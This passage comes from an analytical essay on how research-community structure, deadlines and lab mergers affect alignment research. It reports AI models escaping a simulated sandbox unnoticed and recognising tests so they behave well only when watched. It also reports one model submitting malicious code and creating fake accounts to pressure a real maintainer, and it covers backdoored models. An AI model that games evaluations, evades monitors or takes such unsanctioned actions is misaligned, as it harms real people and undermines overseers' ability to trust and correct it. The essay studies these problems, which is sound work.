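The ring did worst, although it is sparser than the complete network, probably because of how it passed formulas along. Agents in the ring took turns, and each saw the newest formula from the agent before it, so one formula could reach every agent in a single round. Agents in the complete network had more to choose from because each saw four colleagues' formulas from the previous round. The ring is also quite different from Zollman's cycle, in which researchers collect their own evidence.

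Increasing the number of separate attempts helped more than any form of communication. When the researchers divided the 50 calls among ten independent agents instead of giving them all to one, the average error fell to about a fifth of the single agent's. On a typical problem, the error fell by only about 22%.

The results also depended on how the computer chose a team's final answer, because a team can abandon a good idea and not return to it. If the computer could pick only from the last round's formulas, the complete network's average error was about 5.6 times that of independent agents, though a minority of problems accounted for most of the difference.

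These results are weak evidence of how stronger agents would do in real research. The Qwen model was weak, and even ten independent copies beat guessing the average on only 38 of the 100 problems. The agents also never found out how well their formulas fitted, so they couldn't learn from failure as Anthropic's agents did. The ring did worse again with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on 41 problems, but the results for the star and the complete network remained unclear.

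### Would a mixture of models do better?

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse teams of AI agents than from a single very capable one. They describe three ways to make agents differ: adding randomness to their output, giving them different roles or perspectives, and building them from different data or designs. They consider the last the deepest difference. If a model lacks information about a certain chemical interaction, a copy that checks its work will generally lack it too, whatever role it plays.

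Part of their case rests on Zollman's models and the traditional ulcer story, which the publication record does not support well, but the argument about shared gaps doesn't depend on either. The experiments also suggest that differences that are easier to introduce can help, since a random start was enough to spread out the copies in He and colleagues' map search.

There is less evidence about mixing models. Chen, Tong and colleagues tried teams that combined models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the ways of organizing a group ranked much as before, so how the agents worked together still mattered. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes may overlap. Neither Anthropic study mixed models within a research team, so they don't show whether a mixed team would have kept pursuing more approaches or noticed errors that copies of Claude missed.

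## Speed against accuracy when time is short

Most ways of keeping rival theories alive also delay agreement. In Zollman's 2007 simulations, the five fastest small networks were either complete or within three links of complete, while the most reliable ones had almost no links beyond those needed to stay connected. Among networks of six, success rates varied by about ten percentage points, but the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Sometimes a small gain in reliability came with a large delay. The average times cover only the runs in which the community found the better arm.

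### A hundred researchers

The trade-off is most extreme in the largest communities that Rosenstock and colleagues simulated. With 100 researchers and Zollman's success rates of 50% and 50.1%, the complete network settled on the better arm in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average to agree. The cycle found the better arm in every run but took 1,977 rounds. How much the delay matters depends on how long a round lasts.

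| Length of a round | Complete network | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 20 weeks | 38 years |
| One day | 20 days | 5.4 years |
| One hour | 20 hours | 82 days |

The cycle is slow mainly because each researcher in it sees so little evidence. The results are so noisy that a batch of 1,000 trials of B, the better arm, raises the odds in B's favour by only about 0.8% on average. An undecided researcher needs about 1,150 batches to reach a belief of 0.9999, the level at which Zollman counted a run as a success. If everyone in the complete network is testing B, she sees 100 batches per round and reaches that level in about twelve rounds. In the cycle she sees at most three batches per round, so she needs about 380 rounds. Many researchers also start out using A and have to wait for evidence about B to spread from neighbour to neighbour, and the run isn't over until all hundred are convinced.

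This also explains why Zollman's complete networks got faster as they grew while his cycles got slower. Everyone in a complete network sees a new member's results, whereas adding a member to a cycle mostly means there is one more person to convince.

The cycle's practical delay is probably shorter than 1,977 rounds, since most of its members may be using B long before the last one is nearly certain.

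### When is the delay worth it?

Let L be the loss if the community settles on the worse theory, and C the cost of the extra delay. The cycle reduces the chance of a wrong consensus from 0.88% to about zero, so it is worth having only if:

0.0088 × L > C

The cycle is therefore worth using only if choosing the wrong treatment would do at least 114 times as much harm as the delay. Suppose the wrong choice would eventually lead to 10,000 deaths. The cycle would prevent 88 of them on average, so it is worth using if the delay causes fewer than 88 deaths. That might be true of an 82-day delay, but hardly of one lasting 38 years.

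In a small community, the slower network can be a much better choice. The most reliable network of six researchers is right about ten percentage points more often than the least reliable, so settling on the wrong theory needs to be only about ten times as harmful as the delay to justify using the slower network.

These ratios assume that the new method is better. As Zollman points out, if it is worse, every network ends up with the old method, and extra links only speed this up. A community that gives the new method a 50% chance of being better should therefore halve the expected gain, which raises the ratio for 100 researchers from 114 to about 227. On easier problems, where Rosenstock and colleagues found no Zollman effect, the slower network has no benefit to offset the delay.

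### What a deadline changes

The calculation so far assumes that the community can wait until it agrees. If there is a deadline, a community that is still divided has to act anyway, and it may choose badly.

Let q be the chance that the deadline arrives before the slow network has agreed, and let d be the chance that a divided community picks the better theory. If the fast network always finishes in time, the slow one is the better choice only if:

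(1 − q) × (slow − fast) > q × (fast − d)

Here "slow" and "fast" are each network's chance of being right once its members have agreed. The left side is what the community gains from the slow network if it finishes in time, and the right side is what the community loses if it doesn't.

If a divided community would do no better than a coin toss, the cycle is worth choosing for the 100 researchers only if its chance of missing the deadline is below 1.8%. When one network is right 90% of the time and another 80%, roughly the range among Zollman's networks of six, the limit for the more accurate network is 25%. That limit rises to 67% if a divided community would choose correctly three times in four, which is possible because the majority may already favour the better theory.

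Which of two networks does better can therefore depend on the deadline. Most complete networks of 100 agents would have agreed by a deadline at round 100, long before most cycles had. Jonard and colleagues' simulations showed a milder version of this effect, with sparser networks doing best when communities had more rounds.

A community can avoid much of the trade-off by keeping its links and making it harder for members to abandon an option. Rosenstock and colleagues favour this kind of remedy. Suppose all 100 members of the complete network had to test B for 20 rounds before anyone could abandon it. Each member would see 2,000 batches, and by a rough calculation, fewer than one community in a thousand would then settle on the worse arm. The complete network would be nearly as reliable as the cycle and take about as long as it normally does. The drawback is that members who doubt B have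 to spend 20 rounds on it, and if B is worse, that work is mostly wasted.

### Forecasts of AGI

In AI alignment, people usually think of the deadline as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of cognitive abilities. Alignment mistakes might be much harder to correct after that.

Prominent forecasts from late 2026 put AGI a few years away. In October, Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, said he expected AGI in two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

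The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, its most bullish member had given the first milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If a research community has to choose a theory before such AI arrives, its deadline can move by a year or more while it is still deciding.

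Some forecasts are longer, but recent long forecasts have done badly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. That forecast was about mathematics, not AGI, but its failure suggests that researchers' long forecasts deserve some suspicion. Progress could still stall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which AI can't get much further without a new idea, or more chips and electricity than exist, though Anthropic considers this unlikely.

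Suppose alignment researchers could reach an agreement by the end of 2027 that is 90% likely to be right, or one much sooner that is 80% likely to be right. If the deadline is AI that can automate all white-collar work, the AI Futures Project's forecast gives a 35% to 65% chance that it comes before the slower agreement. Even 35% is too high to justify waiting if a field still divided at the deadline would choose at random, but waiting is just worthwhile even at 65% if the field would choose correctly three times in four. A field that expects a short deadline should therefore work out in advance how it would choose if it were still divided.

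### Which parts of research AI speeds up

The number of research rounds left matters more than the number of years, and AI is making some rounds shorter. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

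The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers work faster also has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments.

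AI has sped up programming and well-specified experiments the most. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

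People still have the advantage over AI models in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing when an approach is a dead end. Mistakes in that last judgement produce lock-in. Anthropic tested a related skill by asking models to suggest the next step at moments taken from real research sessions. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time when the researcher had gone off course, but the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

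Experiments also need computing power, which AI labour can't replace. Kwa (2026), in a note published by METR, estimates the effect of Anthropic's engineers producing eight times as much code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, their total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Overall research speeds up only about 1.8 times, because computing power has not changed. Kwa warns that counting lines of code may overstate the gain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

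The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a research round can get, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a round takes ten days: four to write code, three to run the experiment and three for people to check and interpret the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the round still takes 6.4 days, and even instant coding would only reduce it to six. Anthropic has run into this limit because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it. Hourly rounds are realistic only when a computer can run and score the whole experiment, as in Anthropic's studies with teams of research agents.

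Faster research doesn't necessarily give alignment researchers more rounds before AGI, because AGI also arrives sooner. In the ten-day example, rounds become about 1.6 times as fast. If progress towards AGI becomes twice as fast over the same period, a project that would have had time for 100 rounds now has time for only 78. This could easily happen if alignment research depends more on human judgement than capabilities research does. But AI agents can also do much of the labour needed to keep testing an unpopular approach, so a field could use some of the time saved to preserve diversity.

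### Agree quickly or wait?

The case for quick agreement is that a field with little time left can't benefit much from a better answer that arrives late. Researchers also need time to apply what they agree on. If it takes six months to build an alignment approach into a company's main model, a consensus reached one month before AGI is five months too late. Continued disagreement also diverts people and computing power from making one approach work.

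The case for waiting is that a wrong consensus about alignment could be impossible to reverse. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They want an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace. Anthropic similarly warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. If L is that large, cutting the chance of error by even 0.88 percentage points could justify a long delay.

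But a large L doesn't settle the matter, because delay can lead to the same disaster. If one careful developer waits, a less careful one may reach AGI first and make the mistake instead. Let r be the increase in the chance of disaster that the delay itself causes. Ignoring its other costs, waiting is then worthwhile only if:

0.0088 × L > r × L

L cancels out, so the result depends on whether r is below 0.88 percentage points, regardless of how bad the disaster would be. If reliability improves by ten points, the limit on r rises to ten points. A developer in a close race could easily exceed the first limit and perhaps the second.

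The value of r depends on what other developers do. Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and expects that it would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. A verified pause by all of them would keep r small and also postpone the deadline, giving researchers longer to test rival approaches. Whether a merger of the leading labs could give researchers the same extra time is a separate question, because it would also change who shares results with whom.

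## Whether alignment research fits the bandit model

The warning about lock-in applies to alignment research only if that research resembles a bandit problem. Researchers in Zollman's models choose between options whose success rates never change, and they see every success and failure. They learn about an option only when someone tries it, they choose whichever currently looks best, and their errors are independent. Alignment research departs somewhat from all of these assumptions. Some departures make lock-in less likely, but shared error is more serious because it can lead a whole field to a wrong answer regardless of how its members communicate.

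### The arms

Alignment researchers have many more than two arms to choose from. Wen and colleagues say that exciting research directions far outnumber the people available to work on them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven influential directions and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. One condition is that AI systems learn to deceive their developers early in training, and another is that people find judging an answer about as hard as producing one.

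| Approach | How it works | Conditions that could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly | 5 of 7 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and outperforms it | 6 |
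| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, and change it | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a new AI on the combined result | 2 |

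These counts are the judgements of two researchers, who are more pessimistic about the last two approaches in their discussion than in their table. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which can limit the harm from a model even if its training went wrong.

### Success is often a matter of argument

Weak-to-strong training comes close to a bandit problem because it has a score, but Wen and colleagues point out that most alignment research has no similar score. Suppose one team finds the internal activity that accompanies a model's lies, while another halves the rate at which a model flatters its users. Nobody could assign the two approaches comparable success rates, such as 60% for the first and 50% for the second.

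Companies therefore judge the safety of their models partly by argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment in high-stakes settings on eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's report to work from and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

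Without a common score, one disappointing experiment is less likely to make everyone drop an approach, because researchers can disagree about what it means. Kuhn thought such disagreement kept rival theories alive. But people who can't compare results directly may rely on the opinions of prominent colleagues, and a hub in the network can do more damage when people share conclusions than when they share data.

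### Approaches that improve with work

Zollman acknowledges that past success can raise or lower the chance of future success, but suggests that these effects might roughly balance in some fields.

They are unlikely to balance for an alignment approach that depends on unfinished tools. Representation engineering works only if researchers can find the relevant activity inside a model. One tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, separates that activity into recognizable concepts, but Dung and Mai say it still has significant problems with scale and evaluation.

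Suppose the first project in such an approach has a 30% chance of success, and each project improves the tools enough to raise the next one's chance by two percentage points. A rival approach has a constant 50% success rate. The new approach matches that rate at its eleventh project, but it takes 21 projects to match the rival's expected total of successes. Short-sighted researchers would leave long before then, and more accurate data would make them leave sooner. As in the landscape models, they can get stuck without any bad luck.

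### Success rates that change with each new model

An approach can also become less effective while researchers are still studying it, because the models they are trying to align become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, drew on 25 expert interviews in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* to describe how oversight could degrade. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

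凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes one test in which researchers had models try to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. Earlier models escaped without setting off an alarm in fewer than 15% of their attempts. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, did so in 45% of its attempts, although it refused to try in 64% of all runs.

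A researcher who gives old and new results equal weight will be slow to notice such a change. Suppose her safeguard succeeded in 85% of 1,000 trials on older models but works only 55% of the time on new ones, where a rival safeguard works 70% of the time. She would need another 1,000 trials, all on new models, before her overall estimate fell to 70%.

The opposite mistake, dropping an approach that could work, is harder to correct. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning (training by reward) mostly failed on their small models, but they think such ideas might work on more capable ones. If a field dropped an approach after it failed on small models, nobody would find out whether it works on more capable ones. A long record of failure therefore doesn't justify dropping an approach for good, because someone has to test it again when the models change.

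### Learning from someone else's approach

Lock-in also requires that researchers learn about an approach only by pursuing it, but a single alignment experiment can provide evidence about several approaches. Dung and Mai describe a 2024 study of models with a *backdoor*, which made them misbehave only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training, including RLHF, could fail to remove the backdoor. Anyone who read the study learned something about every method it tested.

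Evidence about one approach can also favour another. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Wang and colleagues traced this to internal activity associated with "evil" characters the model had learned about in its original training. Dung and Mai infer that representation engineering could probably guard against the problem, so a failure of ordinary training counted in favour of a different approach.

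Researchers get much less of this evidence about approaches that nobody has tried at full scale. Dung and Mai know of no leading model that developers trained by iterated amplification. The assumption that people have to pursue an approach to learn about it therefore best fits the most neglected approaches, which are also the most at risk from lock-in. Evidence also goes missing because, as Wen and colleagues note, researchers typically publish only what finally worked, so one team can spend months repeating another's failed attempt.

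### Rivals or layers of protection?

A doctor in the two-drug example has to choose one drug for each patient, but a developer can use several alignment methods on the same model. Dung and Mai say RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering combine fairly easily. Debate and iterated amplification are harder to add because they assume a model acquires its abilities and alignment in the same process. Scientist AI needs a new design, and nobody yet knows how well it would combine with the others.

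Engineers call the use of several safeguards *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together about once in ten billion times. But if the safeguards always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together 10% of the time, and the last nine add nothing. Even a 1% chance of something defeating all ten at once keeps the overall risk at 1% or higher, however rarely the safeguards fail for other reasons.

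The best method to add may therefore be one that a researcher in the bandit model would drop. Suppose a developer has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second one that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the risk at 10%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons, reduces it to 3%.

In a bandit problem, a community eventually wants everyone to use the best arm, but alignment researchers who can combine their methods may want to keep several indefinitely, including some that do badly on their own. Researchers and computing power are still limited, so the field can still neglect one of these methods by mistake.

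### Choosing what is cheap now

Companies have a strong reason to prefer the approaches that look best today. Dung and Mai use the term *safety tax* for what developers give up to make a system safe, including performance. RLHF has a low safety tax because it also makes models more useful to customers. Scientist AI has a high one because such systems would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. A company that believed Scientist AI was safer could still reject it for fear of falling behind.

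Zollman's short-sighted researchers leave an approach when its results disappoint them, but a company may abandon an approach, or never try it, because it is too expensive. Limiting communication between companies wouldn't help, since they all face similar commercial pressure and may independently choose the same cheap methods. The three cheapest approaches in Dung and Mai's comparison, RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, could also fail in almost all the same ways. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to pursue the expensive approaches.

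Individual researchers have more freedom, but little time. Wen and colleagues describe a trade-off between well-specified problems and vaguer, riskier ones that need more human judgement. They hope AI agents will take over the first kind, which would free people for the second.

### When every team uses the same flawed test

In the bandit models, enough pooled data will reveal the truth, but adding more data doesn't remove an error that all of the data share. In the ulcer case, for example, Palmer could have examined a thousand more biopsies with the same stain and still missed the bacteria.

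Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real uses but only 1% of tests, because it often recognizes a test and behaves well. Each team runs 1,000 tests. One team's estimate will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%, and the pooled estimate of a hundred teams within about 0.03 points. The teams become more and more certain of an answer that is wrong by four points. In general:

expected squared error = (shared error)² + (one team's random error)² / number of teams

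More teams reduce only the second term. Here, going from one team to a hundred reduces the typical error from 4.01 points to 4.00.

Sparse links don't help against a shared error either. They protect a community because people who see different results can make different mistakes, but a shared error affects the results that everyone sees. In the Bala–Goyal model, suppose the new method, B, succeeds 40% of the time but appears to succeed 60% of the time. Both a cycle and a complete network will then tend to settle on B, although the established method is better, and the cycle will take longer to do so.

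In the original model, people would correct this mistake as they used B. If the test is flawed, using a bad method no longer reveals that it is bad.

A flawed test can still rank methods correctly if its error is the same for all of them. The worst case is a method that increases the test's error. Suppose two training methods leave models misbehaving in 4% and 6% of situations, but a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If the better method's model recognizes 20% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 3.2%. If the worse method's model recognizes 60% of them, its measured rate is 2.4%, so the worse method appears to be better.

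### Models that recognize tests

Real AI models do recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* says research by OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, has shown that leading models can distinguish tests from real use very reliably.

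The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that test awareness had already influenced evaluations of how models behave. They cite work on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3.

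In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses a more direct measurement, which Anthropic made for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. The score was high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. Correcting the results would require knowing whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much, but Anthropic did not report either.

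There is also evidence that alignment training can increase the error. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recalls an early model that mentioned it might be in a test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In later work on o3, some of the alignment training at least doubled the model's awareness of tests. A method could therefore improve a model's score partly by making it better at spotting tests, as in the example of the two training methods. Hobbhahn's figures don't show how much of the improvement came from this.

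Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

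Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. A simulated test might therefore overstate how badly a model would treat people it believed were real. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

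Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The explanation could be improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Improved training would mean the alignment work succeeded, but if the explanation is awareness, the models might still attack someone outside a test. Running the same evaluation more often can't show which explanation is right.

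### Different tests instead of more tests

Researchers can measure the effect by comparing similar cases in which the model does and doesn't suspect a test, but cases without that suspicion are becoming scarce. If a model considers the possibility in 96% of runs, researchers need about 2,500 runs to collect 100 in which it doesn't, and those 100 may be unusual in other ways.

A test with different weaknesses is more useful than a repeat of the same test. Suppose a behavioural test misses 40% of badly aligned models because they recognize it. Ten teams that repeat the test will miss the same 40%. If a second test misses half of those models for unrelated reasons, 20% of badly aligned models will pass both. The second test could examine a model's internal activity, for example, or what it did in real use.

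Other kinds of test have their own problems, and some may get worse at the same time. Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal intentions that its actions don't show, but 凤凰网 reports that, without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous record among models AISI had tested was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

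The need for different tests gives a field another reason to pursue several approaches. Representation engineering researchers build tools that read a model's internal activity, and these can check models that others trained with RLHF. If the field abandons an approach, it may also lose a test that could have shown the decision was wrong, as with the silver stain in the ulcer case. But teams have to compare results to notice that two tests disagree, so shared error is a reason for them to communicate more.

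### Which alignment questions fit the model

| Fit | Question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Which training method best reduces a known fault in a particular model, if the test has reliable right answers? | Methods compete, and researchers can repeat the trials and count successes |
| Partial | Which monitor will work on next year's models? | Researchers can measure success, but the rates change |
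| Partial | Should more people work on debate or on representation engineering? | Neglect can cut off evidence, but approaches improve with work and can support each other |
| Poor | Which combination of safeguards is sufficient? | The answer depends on whether they fail together |
| Poor | Will a model that passes every test behave well when it could do serious harm? | The tests may share an error, and a real trial could be disastrous |

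The results on transient diversity apply fairly directly to the first question, though a field has little to gain from delaying agreement on easy problems. The answer to this question may still hold for only one AI model. A method that Wen and colleagues' agents developed on small models made no clear difference to a production model.

The second and third questions are reasons for more patience than a bandit model would justify. An approach's success on older AI models may be out of date, and another approach may have done poorly only because the tools weren't ready.

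The last two questions matter most for preventing a catastrophe, and Zollman's result does little to answer them. A field could study ten approaches for years, collect a long record of results on each, and still choose badly because all the results came from tests that the models detected as tests.

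## What merging AI labs would change

Several people have proposed putting the development of the most capable AI under one organization. Their arguments are mostly about security, arms races and political power, but a merger would also change how researchers find out which alignment approaches work. It would link people who now work for competitors, put their budgets under one management, and probably leave everyone using the same tools. These changes have different predicted effects, and the extra links are probably the least worrying.

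### One Western project or one international project

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published versions of both ideas. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western project with several competing ones. They find it very unclear which would be better, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

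Part of their worry is a loss of pluralism, meaning that fewer people and organizations would have a say in the future. This is a political argument and doesn't show that a single lab would do worse research, but they also mention effects on research. Competing projects have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems and to publish safety work that makes them look responsible. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, might innovate less, and would face fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose its failings.

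But projects that no longer raced each other could spend more on safety and slow down at the most dangerous moment. Hadshar and Davidson don't know how these effects would balance. Regulation might reduce racing without a merger, and a merger might prompt China to speed up. Hadshar and Davidson also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. If the risk is higher, a merger's effect on alignment research matters more.

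Will MacAskill describes a larger merger in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A coalition of democratic countries would pay one or more companies to develop AGI and would ban frontier training elsewhere in their territory. MacAskill thinks being able to pause, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable, but he also sees drawbacks, including reduced innovation and bureaucratic incompetence. He tentatively favours the plan, though in a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version he says he has become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

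The United States would have 52% of the votes in this project, and most decisions would need only a simple majority. Choosing what values and rules to build into the AI would need two thirds. MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include how to divide researchers among alignment approaches, so the United States could decide that alone or leave it to the contractors. If the project hired three companies and let each follow its own research plan, alignment research could stay about as varied as it is now, even within a single project.

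### More links and more data

Zollman's original result suggests that linking everyone is dangerous, but the danger shrinks as a community grows. Suppose four labs each have 25 researchers who share everything within their lab and nothing with other labs. By the formula from the earlier sections, each lab has at most about a 4% chance of abandoning the better arm if starting beliefs are random. If the labs merge into one complete network of 100, the maximum falls to about 1%.

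The separate labs are still safer in one respect, because the chance that all four abandon the better arm is only about three in a million. If even one keeps using it, the others can learn from that lab later. But merging raises that chance to at most 1%, which is a weak reason to oppose a merger, and Rosenstock and colleagues found no rise at all on easier problems. The number of links alone is a poor argument that a large unified lab will lock itself into the wrong approach.

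The result is a little more worrying for small research programmes inside a large lab. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on one kind of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. If only ten people in a merged lab can test a less popular approach, the chance that they all wrongly abandon it is at most about 11%, compared with about 5.5% for two separate teams of five. Having more staff doesn't reduce this risk if the others never consider the approach.

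A merger also gives each decision more evidence. If the better arm succeeds 51% of the time, a lab that runs 1,000 trials gets a misleading batch about 25% of the time. Four labs that pool their trials get a misleading total about 10% of the time. The merged lab would therefore make a better immediate choice between the two arms. Four separate labs would disagree more often, but all four would be misled together only about 0.4% of the time.

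Separate labs could get the benefit of pooling by publishing everything, but companies keep some results secret and researchers rarely publish failures. A merged lab could collect both, as long as its staff recorded them.

### One body with the budget

Researchers in Zollman's model can test whatever they like. In a company, somebody has to approve the staff and computing power for an experiment, and a merger would reduce the number of people who can give that approval.

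Merging the labs under one research director would raise the risk of missing the better arm far more than linking their researchers would. In the earlier calculation, a director who assigns everyone to the arm she favours misses the better one between 50% and 69% of the time. Four independent directors would all miss it between 6% and 23% of the time.

A real director can listen to her staff, so these figures exaggerate the problem. But competition also protects researchers who fail to convince their director. A researcher whose project Google DeepMind cancels can take the idea to Anthropic, OpenAI or a new company. The researcher would have nowhere to take it if the approach needed frontier models and only one organization could train them.

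### Similar people and the same tests

The low failure rates for large communities depend on having at least one member who starts out almost certain that the better arm is better. A merged lab with one hiring process and one idea of good research might not employ such a person.

Suppose the initial beliefs of the merged lab's 100 researchers all fall between 0.5 and 0.7, instead of anywhere between 0 and 1. The most confident researcher would start at about 0.7, and the upper limit on the chance of abandoning the better arm would rise from about 1% to 43%. The true figure would be lower, because 100 people produce a lot of evidence before anyone reconsiders, but the lab's size would protect it much less than before.

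AI research agents could make a lab's views even more uniform. Today Anthropic and OpenAI can each use their own models to propose and run experiments. A merged lab would have a strong reason to use its best model for everything, and copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge.

The merged lab would also save money by using one set of safety tests, but any flaw in them would then affect everyone's evidence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, describes such a flaw. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic then weakened the internal activity associated with this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%.

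The 8% figure needs some caution because changing a model's internal activity can have side effects. Still, running the original tests again would have produced only more zeros. Anthropic found the problem without a competitor's help because it employed people who used a different kind of evidence. A merged lab could do the same if it kept several kinds of test. It would also need someone free to report bad news, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks.

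Separate companies can also lock into the wrong theory, because their staff read the same papers, move between employers and often use the same public benchmarks. How much variety a merger would destroy depends on how much there is now.

### How independent are four groups?

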